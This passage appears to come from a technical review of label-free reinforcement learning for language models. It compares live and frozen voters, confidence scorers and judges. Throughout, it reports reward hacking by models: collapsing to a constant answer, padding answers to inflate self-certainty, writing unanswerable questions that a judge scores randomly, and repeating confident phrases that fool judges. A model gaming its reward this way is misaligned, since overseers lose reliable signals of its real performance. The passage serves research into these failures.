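| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, MATH | 29.8 | 38.8 | 39.3 | 40.6 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DAPO | 31.2 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, DAPO | 29.8 | 35.0 | 36.9 | 39.0 | 40.7 |

The slow teacher beats the frozen one in all four settings, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. Zhang and colleagues also tracked how often each kind of label was right. The slow teacher's labels improved steadily, the frozen teacher's stayed about as accurate as at the start, and the live vote's improved briefly before their accuracy fell almost to zero. This is direct evidence that fixed labels limit how much the model can improve, and that a slow teacher can raise that limit without the collapse seen with the live vote.

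The live-vote scores average 58, which is surprisingly high for a method whose labels end up almost all wrong. A collapsed solver could not score that well, so the scores presumably come from checkpoints saved before the collapse. If so, the table compares the methods at their best and understates the gap between them at the end of training.

The averages also slightly overstate how well the slow teacher does compared with true answers, because it does especially well on GSM8K, an easy test of school-level word problems. After DAPO training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.0% on GSM8K with the slow teacher and 87.2% with true answers. On AIME 2024, it scored 16.4% with the slow teacher and 24.6% with true answers.

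Another version of the method also used live labels but was designed to make them harder to exploit. A larger model reworded each question, and the majority answer to one wording became the label for the other. Training stayed stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. Zhang and colleagues suggest that MATH problems may be easier to reword in varied ways. A simpler weakness is that a solver answering 0 to both wordings agrees with itself perfectly. Rewording makes accidental agreement less likely, but the solver can still change the labels by changing its answers.

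A slow teacher doesn't completely rule this out either. If the solver settled permanently on a constant answer, the teacher would eventually drift towards it. At the final rate of 0.01% a step, the teacher would need about 6,900 steps to move halfway to a solver that had stopped changing, while the plotted DAPO runs last about 300 steps. The protection may therefore last far longer than the experiments did, but nobody has shown that in a longer run.

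### How general the collapse is

The constant answer has appeared in several models. When Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with live votes, it improved at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. They print two of its responses from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gives 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derives the right expression for the maximum speed of a wheel and again answers 0. Both responses received the full reward of 1. Two examples can't show that every answer was 0, but Rahman and colleagues do describe the model as converging on a single output.

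These responses are odder than the incoherent text in the earlier collapse, because the model evidently could still solve the problems but no longer reported the solutions. Zhang and colleagues found the same thing in one of their vote-trained models, which reasoned correctly to 142 and then answered 0.

Run length explains some of the differences between the results. The table compares four sets of live-vote runs, with the number of passes calculated from the batch sizes.

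| Model | Problems | Steps × problems per step | Passes | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 (DAPO) | 1,200 × 16 | 1.1 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 (science) | 846 × 64 | 53 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 14,100 (DAPO, English) | About 300 × 128 | 2.7 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 29,000 (DeepScaleR) | 26 × 256 | 0.2 | No |

The one model that didn't collapse had by far the shortest run. Collapse occurred both with problems new to the solver and with problems repeated dozens of times, so it requires neither novelty nor repetition. Rahman and colleagues give 496 updates as their standard run length, and a run of that length would have ended before the science collapse began.

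Length is not the only factor in collapse, however. Shafayat and colleagues repeated their experiment on Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger and more general model, which also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH. Neither model collapsed in the time available when trained on only the easiest third of DAPO, which for the smaller model meant three full passes. They could pick out the easy problems without knowing any answers, by keeping those on which the original model's votes agreed most. The smaller model's average reward on these problems quickly settled at around 0.9, so most attempts already agreed and more agreement could add little reward.

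They saw something similar when they trained directly on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. For nearly every problem, the solver settled on an answer that it gave on every attempt, so the advantages fell to zero and learning stopped. Accuracy stayed high because this happened before the solver could find a single answer to give to all the problems.

The model's earlier training also matters. In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematics, improved under live votes and kept its gains. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward rose. Rahman and colleagues then trained the base version of this Llama model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by worked solutions. After that it could learn from votes, so the failure isn't a fixed property of the Llama family. Zhang and colleagues, however, report that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct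 gained nine points on average from live votes on MATH without this extra training. The two groups used different training problems and may have picked their checkpoints differently, so it is hard to say which result is more typical of the model.

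## Confidence rewards with a live and with a frozen scorer

A majority vote works only when a program can tell whether two answers agree, which is easy for numbers and hard for essays. A confidence reward avoids this limit by scoring an answer from the probabilities a language model assigns while writing or reading it. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses one in a training method called Intuitor, which has no answer key, vote or separate judge. The scorer can be the current solver, whose probabilities change with every update, or a frozen copy of the original model. Storing the labels made vote training more stable, but freezing Intuitor's scorer made training collapse.

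### How self-certainty works

Before each token, a language model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. *Self-certainty* measures how far these probabilities are from uniform, meaning equal for every entry, and averages the distance over the whole answer. For an answer of T tokens and a vocabulary of V entries, the formula is

self-certainty = −(1 / (T × V)) × Σₜ Σⱼ log(V × pₜⱼ),

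where pₜⱼ is the probability of entry j at position t. If all entries are equally likely, V × p is 1 everywhere, every logarithm is zero, and the score is zero. The table gives the score at one position for an invented vocabulary of four entries.

| Probabilities of the four entries | Self-certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.90, with the rest shared equally | 1.19 |
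| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.27 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 |

A model that splits nearly all its probability about evenly between two entries gets a slightly higher self-certainty score here than one that gives 90% to a single entry. The formula weights every entry equally, and the first model gives two of them probabilities close to zero. Entropy weights each entry by its own probability, so it rates the second model as more confident. In a real vocabulary, nearly all entries are implausible at any given position, so self-certainty mostly measures how close to zero their probabilities are.

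Intuitor samples several answers to each problem and replaces the usual GRPO reward with their self-certainty scores. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, small differences in score count as much as large ones. In a group of two answers, scores of 1.20 and 1.21 give advantages of −1 and +1, and so do scores of 0.5 and 2.

Some of the vote runs on easy problems were protected because learning stopped once every attempt agreed. Self-certainty rewards remove this protection because their scores almost never tie, so the solver keeps changing even when all its attempts agree.

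GRPO treats each score as a fixed number when it computes an update. Zhao and colleagues also tried training the solver to optimise its self-certainty directly. Accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. With direct optimisation, the solver can raise its score by making its probabilities more extreme, without writing a better answer.

### When confidence tracks correctness

Language models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, where they are also more often wrong. Three of Intuitor's developers had earlier found self-certainty useful for choosing the best of several candidate answers. If a solver's confident attempts at a problem are usually its correct ones, rewarding confidence makes correct attempts more frequent.

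Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. Each update used 128 problems with seven answers each, and the run lasted 58 updates, about one pass through the problems. Accuracy on 500 held-out MATH problems rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for training on true answers. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the score rose from 9.3% to 15.3%, whereas it fell to 8.5% with training on true mathematics answers. After Intuitor training, the solver's correct answers to the MATH problems had higher self-certainty on average than its incorrect ones.

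Confidence doesn't have to track correctness very closely to produce gains like these. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 9.0% on the MATH problems. Intuitor raised the score to 53.0%, but much of the improvement probably came from learning to write a coherent answer in the expected format. A reward that favours coherent text can teach this even if it scores bad proofs as highly as good ones.

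The method requires a model that already has some competence. Intuitor failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B's base version, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the model's unfamiliarity with the chat format. Incomplete questions also lowered test scores, because a model can be more confident when inventing text that resembles a problem than when answering one it can't solve. These drops were usually small, and the models recovered on cleaner data.

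In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 MATH problems for 100 rounds, rewarding answers whose tokens had a high average log probability. On 22 problems, the solver became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer switched between right and wrong. The outcome depended mainly on whether the highest-scoring attempt was usually correct.

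They conclude that confidence rewards sharpen the preferences a model already has, so success depends on how well confidence and correctness agree before training, which varies from problem to problem. In a follow-up, they trained the solver separately on each of six problems whose highest-scoring attempt was mostly wrong. Two other problems still went from wrong to right, but both had also done so when the solver trained on them directly. The follow-up therefore shows that sharpening can spread to problems where confidence already agrees with correctness, but these two cases can't show how common such problems are.

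### The frozen and live scorers

Zhao and colleagues ran Intuitor in two ways to test whether the scorer should change during training. In the live run, the current solver scored its own answers. In the frozen run, the original model supplied the probabilities used to score each answer. Both runs used 224 answers per update, a quarter of the usual 896.

Around update 100, the solver in the frozen run found an exploit. After answering the given problem, it added another problem that was already solved. This raised its self-certainty score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy on validation problems collapsed. The live run showed no such exploit and stayed stable.

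The exploit works because self-certainty is an average over tokens. Suppose a solution to a hard problem has 200 tokens with an average score of 0.43. If the solver adds 200 tokens of predictable text with an average score of 2.08, the score for the whole answer rises to 1.25, even though the solution itself hasn't improved.

The evidence for this comparison is thin. Zhao and colleagues don't state which model they used for it, how long the runs lasted or how many seeds they tried. Elsewhere in the paper, the default is Qwen2.5-3B trained on MATH, with seven answers per problem. If they kept those settings here, each update covered 32 problems, and the exploit appeared after about 3,200 problems, less than half a pass through the dataset.

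The live scorer also averages over tokens and should also find easy text predictable, so it isn't obvious why it resisted the exploit. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the reward evolving with the solver, but they don't test how that helps. The live solver may grow more confident in its ordinary solutions. If these came to score 1.90 in the example above, adding the easy text would raise the average only to 1.99. The gain from the exploit would then be much smaller relative to other differences between answers. The frozen model's confidence in hard reasoning may stay low however often the solver gets it right, so easy text would keep its advantage.

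Scoring only the text up to the first boxed answer would be a simple test of this. The added problem would then earn no reward under either scorer. If the frozen run still collapsed, this exploit would not be the only problem.

Live scoring also failed to prevent a very similar behaviour in a larger model. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B already tended to solve the problem it was given and then start on an unrelated one. Under Intuitor's original settings, with the live scorer, this tendency grew during training. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a severe behavioural collapse. They got training to work by simplifying the system prompt, lowering the learning rate and sampling more answers per problem, so it is hard to say which change mattered most.

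The prompt may also have helped Qwen2.5-3B. On MATH, it included an instruction to stop immediately after giving the boxed answer, which the prompt for the 1.5-billion-parameter model lacked. If the frozen run used the same prompt, the instruction evidently didn't keep the solver from continuing past its answer there. But in the live run, it may have made added problems rare enough that training had little chance to reinforce them.

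### Other live confidence rewards

Experiments by He and colleagues help test whether live scoring is enough to prevent reward hacking with other measures of confidence too. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 DAPO problems and compared five internal rewards, all of which the current solver computed for itself. The settings were tuned separately for each reward. By default, each update used 64 problems with eight answers each, and there was no penalty for moving away from the original model.

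| Reward | Score for an answer | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 if it matches the most common answer, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the token probabilities from uniform | Gradual decline |
| Token-level entropy | Minus the average entropy of the token probabilities | Repetitive text |
| Trajectory-level entropy | Average log probability of the tokens written | Repetitive text |
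| Probability | Product of the probabilities of the tokens written | Very short answers |

The last two failures follow from the formulas. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token answer has a total probability of about 0.35 and a 100-token answer has about 0.00003. Rewarding the product of the token probabilities therefore favours short answers.

Averaging the log probabilities removes this bias but lets a model raise its score by padding. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.9 have an average log probability of −0.105. Adding a hundred repeated tokens with a probability of 0.999 raises the average to −0.053.

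Zhao and colleagues found similar problems in their own comparisons. After only a few updates, an entropy reward led Qwen2.5-1.5B to write the same character whatever the prompt. On Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy with the entropy reward peaked at about the same level as with Intuitor but then declined steadily, while accuracy with Intuitor stayed near its peak for the rest of the two-pass run. Rewarding the total log probability quickly made answers shorter. The solver supplied the probabilities live in each case, so a live scorer doesn't prevent reward hacking in general.

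The reason self-certainty is more robust is less clear. He et al. suggest that comparing each distribution with a uniform one sharpens it less aggressively than maximising probability directly. That may be right, but self-certainty is still an average over tokens, and the solver in the frozen run showed that padding can raise it.

### Whether live self-certainty stays stable

He and colleagues tracked the internal reward, accuracy on three mathematics competitions, the entropy of the solver's token probabilities and the length of its answers. They also tracked *reward accuracy*, which is how often the internal reward agrees with the reward a true answer key would give.

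Suppose the true answer is 12, and of the solver's eight attempts, five give 15, two give 12 and one gives 9. The vote rewards the five wrong answers and not the two right ones. It matches the answer key only on the 9, which both leave unrewarded, so reward accuracy is 1/8. If the solver later gives 15 on all eight attempts, the internal reward reaches its maximum and reward accuracy falls to zero.

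In He and colleagues' main vote run, accuracy on the competition tests at first matched or exceeded the accuracy reached by training on true answers. Later, reward accuracy and test accuracy fell while the internal reward kept rising. Entropy also dropped faster than in the true-answer run. For all five rewards, they varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of answers per problem and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline, though some delayed it considerably.

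Self-certainty and majority voting declined most slowly. Neither collapsed within one pass through the data, and both kept higher test accuracy than the other rewards. When He and colleagues combined the most stable settings for majority voting and trained for longer, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes. There is no particular reason to expect self-certainty to collapse at the same point.

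Their theory also covers self-certainty less fully than the other rewards. They prove, under assumptions similar to those in the earlier majority-vote calculation, that vote training concentrates all probability on the initial majority answer. They also sketch an extension to rewards that rise with the probability of the answer, but self-certainty need not rise with it. In the four-entry example, a position with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 2.08 even if the solver writes one of the unlikely entries. He and colleagues still expect self-certainty to sharpen the solver's outputs, but their evidence for this is mainly experimental.

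The difference in run length makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. A standard Intuitor run on MATH used about 52,000 answers, and the frozen scorer failed after about 22,000 answers. One pass through DAPO, at eight answers per problem, takes about 136,000 answers. DAPO problems are also harder, and the models differ.

The missing penalty for moving away from the original model is another difference, but probably not a decisive one. When Zhao and colleagues removed the penalty from Intuitor, accuracy on the MATH problems fell from 61.2% to 59.8% and the programming score fell from 15.3% to 8.1%, but the model didn't collapse.

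The experiments suggest that a live self-certainty scorer still fails, but later and more gradually than a frozen one. It is also sensitive to settings. With Qwen2.5-7B, a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ led to a decline after a short improvement, while 1 × 10⁻⁶ kept training stable. He and colleagues didn't run self-certainty with a frozen scorer in their five-way comparison, so we can't tell from that comparison how much of the delay comes from live scoring.

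### What affects the time to collapse

The starting model strongly affects how soon training fails. He and colleagues trained seven models on votes, with settings chosen to speed up failure, and reward accuracy fell below 1% after between 14 and 195 steps. Models that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training on true answers. Both results may depend on how often the model already favours correct answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models on true answers, so they propose using it to choose a model for reinforcement learning.

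With votes on 32 problems, training never collapsed in 600 steps across three seeds, whereas with 512 problems it always did. The solver reached near-complete agreement on the 32 problems, but its overall behaviour changed much less. Even when almost all of the initial votes on a set of 32 were wrong, performance on other mathematics problems improved. Confidence rewards may not behave the same way, because self-certainty can keep rising after the answers agree.

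Another experiment shows that a fixed reward can fail too. He and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 1,024 problems, took the majority votes once, and made 1,024 updates from this set of answers. Agreement with the votes reached 100%, and accuracy on all three competition tests fell to zero. They present this as confirmation that training can reach the optimum their theory predicts. But that optimum only requires the solver to give its original majority answer to each training problem, and some of those answers were presumably right. The zero accuracy on the tests therefore suggests that the updates damaged the solver more than the optimum requires. Because the solver never wrote new answers between updates, the experiment is a poor guide to ordinary training with stored labels.

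A live scorer can also recover from an exploit if checking a solution is easier than finding one. In the Countdown task, a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, which is much harder than checking a proposed calculation. He et al. had Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base check their own solutions and trained them on the verdicts. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, apparently because the solver was exploiting the checker, and then recovered to above 0.5. The true success rate kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

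### A live annotator alongside true answers

In *STEPS*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) compared live and frozen versions of a model with a more limited role. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with known answers. An *annotator* picked out the important reasoning steps in correct solutions, covering at most a quarter of the tokens, and gave each step a general label such as "case split". The solver learned on those tokens by self-distillation. Its teacher was a copy of the solver, renewed every ten training steps, that received the label as a hint.

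This guidance lasted only 40 of the 300 training steps. It had full strength for the first ten, and then ordinary GRPO with true answers gradually replaced it on the selected tokens. GRPO applied to the remaining tokens throughout. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests and one science test.

| Annotator | Average accuracy | Gain over GRPO alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.75% | – |
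| Original 8B model, frozen | 79.67% | +0.92 points |
| Separate 32B model, frozen | 79.84% | +1.09 points |
| Current solver, live | 80.65% | +1.90 points |
| Stronger external model, frozen | 81.51% | +2.76 points |

The live annotator did 0.98 points better than its frozen counterpart, but this difference is small relative to the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 4.91 points for the gain from the strongest annotator. If the live annotator's interval is about as wide, it runs from roughly −0.5 to 4.1, which includes zero.

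The comparison also provides little evidence about reward hacking. The annotator controls which tokens receive guidance and what hint the teacher gets, but the true answers still determine the reward. A bad annotation can misdirect the guidance for a while, but the solver can't increase its reward by writing text to influence the annotator.

A live annotator may be better at analysing the solver's current solutions because it improves along with the solver. But the best results came from a frozen annotator that was a stronger model, so the annotator's quality may matter more than keeping it up to date.

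## A search agent whose judge is no longer trained

In STEPS, true answers protected the reward from bad annotations. Agentic Self-Learning (ASL) lacks this protection because the judge's verdict is the reward. In *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used ASL to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer factual questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When they stopped training the judge, progress stalled. They attribute this to the task generator, which had learned to write questions that the judge couldn't score.

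### Three roles in one model

One model plays all three roles and can search in each. The task generator writes a question with a reference answer, and the solver answers the question. The judge's prompt includes the question and the solver's answer but not the reference answer, so the judge has to work out for itself whether to return "correct" or "wrong".

Each iteration trains the roles in turn:

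1. **Task generator.** The judge scores each reference answer several times, and the loop keeps the question only if the average score passes a threshold. The solver then makes several attempts, the judge scores each one, and the entropy of those scores becomes the generator's reward.
2. **Judge.** The judge scores the same attempts again and earns a reward whenever its new verdict matches the stored one.
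3. **Solver.** The solver trains on the questions that passed, with the judge's verdicts as its reward. If more than half of the attempts at a question succeed, the loop later asks the generator for a harder version. Otherwise it asks for an easier one.

The full loop improved with every iteration. Search-R1, a search agent trained on real questions with known answers, learned faster at first but then declined, and the full loop eventually overtook it. Sun and colleagues also adapted Absolute Zero and R-Zero to the search task. Both improved for two iterations and then plateaued.

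### How random scoring pays

If the judge accepts a share q of the attempts, the generator's reward is

entropy = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q).

With eight attempts, the possible rewards are:

| Attempts accepted | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.54 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.81 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1 |

Like R-Few's reward, this one is highest for questions that the solver seems to get right half the time. But the formula uses only the judge's verdicts. Suppose a question has no answer and the judge accepts each attempt with probability 1/2. The entropy of eight such verdicts averages 0.90 bits, the same as when a perfect judge scores a sound question that the solver gets right half the time. No other acceptance rate gives a higher average, so a generator can maximize its average reward by finding questions that the judge scores at random.

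The validity filter should remove these questions, but it relies on the same judge. If the judge's eight verdicts on a reference answer were coin flips, their average would exceed a threshold of 0.5 about 36% of the time and a threshold of 0.75 about 3.5% of the time. Sun and colleagues don't give their threshold. *Search Self-Play* (Lu et al., 2026) uses a filter that relies less on a judge. It gives a model the documents that the task generator found while writing a question, and tests whether the model can then answer the question correctly.

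### Two comparisons of judges

Before building the full loop, Sun and colleagues trained the solver with three rewards: a string match against the known answer, the verdict of the fixed base model, and the verdict of the solver's own current weights. Both judges led to better test accuracy than string matching, presumably because a string match rejects correct answers with unexpected wording. Accuracy was highest with the current weights as judge, and it was still rising.

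They also had the model write sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 46,000 questions and trained a solver on each set using a judge's verdicts. Larger sets gave better results. In both experiments the questions were written before the solver's training began, so no task generator was adapting to the judge.

The later comparison ran the full loop without training the judge. For the first two iterations, training seemed to be working. The reward fell sharply each time training switched between the generator and the solver, then recovered, as expected if each was catching up with the other. By the third iteration, according to Sun and colleagues, the generator was writing questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge scored them almost at random, which kept the generator's reward high, and the solver's test accuracy stopped improving.

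The frozen-judge run in *J-Zero* also kept pace with the full loop at first, then fell behind once its judge could no longer tell good answers from bad ones. In ASL, the generator also has an incentive to produce questions on which the judge can't make that distinction.

Random verdicts help explain why ASL stalled but didn't collapse. If the verdict doesn't depend on the answer, the updates push the solver in no consistent direction, whereas a judge that favoured one kind of bad answer would have trained the solver to give more answers of that kind. The difficulty control also stops working, because about half of the attempts pass on every such question, so the choice between requesting a harder or an easier version becomes nearly random.

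This account fits the reward formula well, but the direct evidence for it is limited. Sun and colleagues show training and test curves without saying how many seeds they ran. They also don't report what share of the questions had no answer, or how inconsistently the judge scored attempts at those questions. Both would be easy to check by trying to answer a sample of the questions and having the judge score the same attempts twice.

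Their measure of difficulty has a similar weakness. They gave a fixed solver 2,000 questions from each iteration of the full loop. Its accuracy fell from one iteration to the next, and they conclude that the questions were getting harder. Accuracy would also fall if more of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong reference answers. One of their printed examples asks for a common ingredient of the spice mix baharat that isn't usually in traditional tavuk göğsü, a Turkish milk pudding. The reference answer is mace, but the generator's notes list cloves and black pepper as typical of baharat, and either seems to fit just as well. A solver that answered "black pepper" could be marked wrong even though the question isn't hard.

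### What was frozen

Sun and colleagues describe the judge in the later comparison as frozen in their abstract and as "non-updating" in their account of the experiment. But that account also says the judge was not explicitly trained, which could mean only that it lost its own training phase, and elsewhere the paper explains that all the roles share parameters. If they also shared them in this run, the judge's weights changed whenever the generator or the solver trained, even though the judge was not trained at judging. If Sun and colleagues instead used a separate copy of the model as the judge, its weights stayed fixed. They don't say which setup they used.

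If the judge was a frozen copy, this is a normal freezing ablation, and its result agrees with the early comparison, in which the fixed judge also did worse than the live one. If the judge shared the solver's weights, the judge that failed here was nearly the same as the one that did better in the early comparison, which also shared the solver's weights and seems to have had no training of its own. The main change between the two experiments would then be the live task generator. Running the full loop with a frozen task generator and an untrained judge would help settle this, but Sun and colleagues don't report such a run.

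Even a judge whose weights never change can change its scores if its input changes. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) showed this in an early experiment that involved no training. One model played both author and judge for 23 college application essays. The judge scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a rubric and wrote feedback, the author revised the essay, and the cycle ran five times. Three people with a background in the humanities rated each essay against the same rubric, and no rater saw two drafts from the same sequence of revisions.

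With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. After that, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and in the last round the human ratings fell. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation, one part of the rubric. With GPT-4, the gap was smaller, and the human ratings recovered in later rounds.

Pan and colleagues also had the same model score each essay without seeing the earlier drafts and feedback. These scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation came largely from the conversation history. The inflation also depended on the author and judge seeing the same number of previous rounds. When one saw one round and the other saw three, the gap between the judge's scores and the human raters' scores was no longer statistically significant. When both saw three rounds, the gap was larger than when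 both saw one. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

An edited prompt can have a similar but more lasting effect, because a system reuses it on later tasks. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt edit in a system that looks for defects. A judge checked whether the system's explanations agreed with the expected ones. The edit copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change.

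### Training the judge on its own verdicts

When Sun and colleagues restored the judge's training phase, the early reward hacking largely disappeared and the solver kept improving for longer. It's less clear what the judge was learning. The procedure they describe stores the judge's verdict on each attempt during the generator's phase and later rewards the judge for reproducing it. The labels are therefore the judge's earlier verdicts, and the only rule checks that the two verdicts match, not that either is true. Yet they also write that the judge's training signal rests on "rule-based verification" and on verifiable correctness, which suggests that something outside the model supplied the labels.

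Training on such labels makes a judge more consistent. Suppose it accepts a certain answer 80% of the time. A stored verdict on that answer is then "correct" with probability 0.8. If the judge goes on accepting 80% of the time, it matches the stored verdict with probability

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the judge always accepts, the probability is 0.80. Training therefore pushes the judge towards whichever verdict it already gives more often, much as majority voting pushes a solver towards its most common answer.

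Consistency alone may be enough to stop the entropy exploit. If the judge accepts 40% of the attempts at an unanswerable question, the generator's average reward for eight attempts is 0.87 bits. If training lowers the acceptance rate to 2%, the average falls to 0.08 bits. It would fall just as far if training raised the rate to 98%, even though those acceptances would be wrong. If the judge accepts exactly half, training on its own labels doesn't move the rate in either direction on average, but the judge may still become more decisive because the same weights also learn from other questions.

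The judge also seems to have become more accurate. Sun and colleagues built a separate test from benchmark questions, pairing each with its true answer and with a wrong answer written by GPT-4o-mini. In the full loop, the judge's accuracy on this test rose with every iteration. The improvement may have come from the judge's own training or from the solver's, since better searching helps with both jobs. The test is also easier in one respect than the judge's work inside the loop, because GPT-4o-mini wasn't trained to write wrong answers that this judge would accept.

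The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats human preference data as a requirement. It warns that if a judge learns only from the loop's own signals, the judge and solver may adapt to each other and settle on a less visible form of reward hacking. ASL gives some evidence against a strict requirement for human data, since training the judge helped without any outside data. But even with a trained judge, the solver's improvement levelled off after several iterations.

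Sun and colleagues then added real verification data to the judge's training in the third iteration. They took 1% of Search-R1's training set and paired each question with its true answer and a synthetic wrong one, as they had for the test. The solver's test accuracy was higher than when the judge trained only on its own verdicts. They conclude that the judge's ability limits the whole loop, and recommend using self-generated labels for most of training and a small amount of real data near the end.

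Because the judge and solver share weights, training the judge on real questions and true answers also changes the solver, so the improvement may come from the solver learning from them directly. A second run could test this by giving the solver the same 1% as ordinary training questions. If that run improved as much, the extra data would have helped without repairing the judge. Some later systems give the judge a better signal without outside answers, by training it on pairs whose ranking is known from how the loop produced them.

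### A mathematics loop with a live judge

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) found reward hacking in a simpler loop with no task generator. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K word problems. The judge's prompt contained a problem, the solver's full solution and its final answer, followed by the question "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the log probability that the judge would reply "Yes".

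At first this worked about as well as training on true answers. Accuracy rose from roughly 30% to above 90% across six trials. When Rentschler and Roberts repeated the setup and let it run far longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with repetitions of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The judge in this long run was live (it used the solver's current weights), so freezing can't have caused the collapse. In a separate experiment, replacing the live judge with a frozen copy of the original Qwen model made little difference. With two other frozen judges, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B, accuracy peaked and then declined. Rentschler and Roberts don't report a long run with the frozen Qwen judge, so their results can't show whether it would have failed earlier or later than the live one.

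Adding more judges didn't prevent the failure. Averaging the log probabilities from the live solver and three frozen models from other families made the reward curve smoother. But the solver still found phrases that most of the judges would accept, and accuracy collapsed again.

### Errors that also fool a frozen judge

A later experiment shows how much of such a rise comes from the answers and how much from a changing judge. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer GSM8K problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without an answer key and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected ones. After two rounds, the share of answers it accepted had risen from 72% to 94%, averaged over three seeds, while its true accuracy had stayed at about 20%.

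Zhou then scored the wrong answers with the original judge, frozen before training. On a subset of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the first round's wrong answers and 89% of the second round's. The answers themselves had become more convincing, so a more lenient judge can't explain the whole rise. Judges from the Llama and Gemma families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before.

Zhou shows that the gap between acceptance and accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, and finds only small gaps where the model was right most of the time. However, the collapse that Rentschler and Roberts report began when accuracy was over 90%. A capable solver gives a judge few wrong answers to accept, but a long enough run can produce more, and Zhou's longest runs had five rounds.

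A small change in the judge's procedure helped far more than freezing or adding judges. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the answer and reject the candidate if unsure, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Zhou also trained on a stricter version, in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the candidate and accepted only an exact match. Across three seeds, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but the solver's accuracy still hardly changed.

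In ASL, a judge that commits to its own answer first might also remove the reward for unanswerable questions. It would rarely reach the same baseless answer as the solver, so it would reject nearly every attempt and the entropy would be close to zero. But the judge has to be able to solve the problems it judges. In a programming test, committing to an answer first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

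In Zhou's experiments with a Gemma model in both roles, three of five seeds showed clear reward hacking and the other two showed none. If ASL's results vary as much between seeds, a single run with an untrained judge could differ from a single run with a trained judge by chance alone.

### Small anchors for judges

Rentschler and Roberts prevented the late collapse by giving the judge the true answers to a small share of the training prompts. Accuracy stayed stable throughout the long training run when the judge had answers to 10% of the prompts, and slipped only slightly when it had answers to 1%.

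They suggest that these examples anchor the judge's notion of correctness. The explanation may be simpler, because the true answers affect the reward directly and the judge isn't trained on them. The solver isn't told which problems have an answer visible to the judge, so if it bluffs on every problem, some bluffs will be checked against the true answer, and the logarithm makes the penalty for those large.

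In an invented example, a judge that doesn't see the true answer assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for a sound solution and 0.99 for a wrong, bluffed one. Bluffing therefore raises the reward by ln(0.99/0.95), about 0.041. A judge that sees the true answer assigns 0.99 for the sound solution and 0.001 for the bluff, so bluffing lowers the reward by ln(0.99/0.001), about 6.9. The table gives the average effect of bluffing on the reward.

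| Share of problems with a true answer | Reward is the log probability | Reward is the plain probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.041 | +0.040 |
| 1% | −0.028 | +0.030 |
| 10% | −0.65 | −0.063 |

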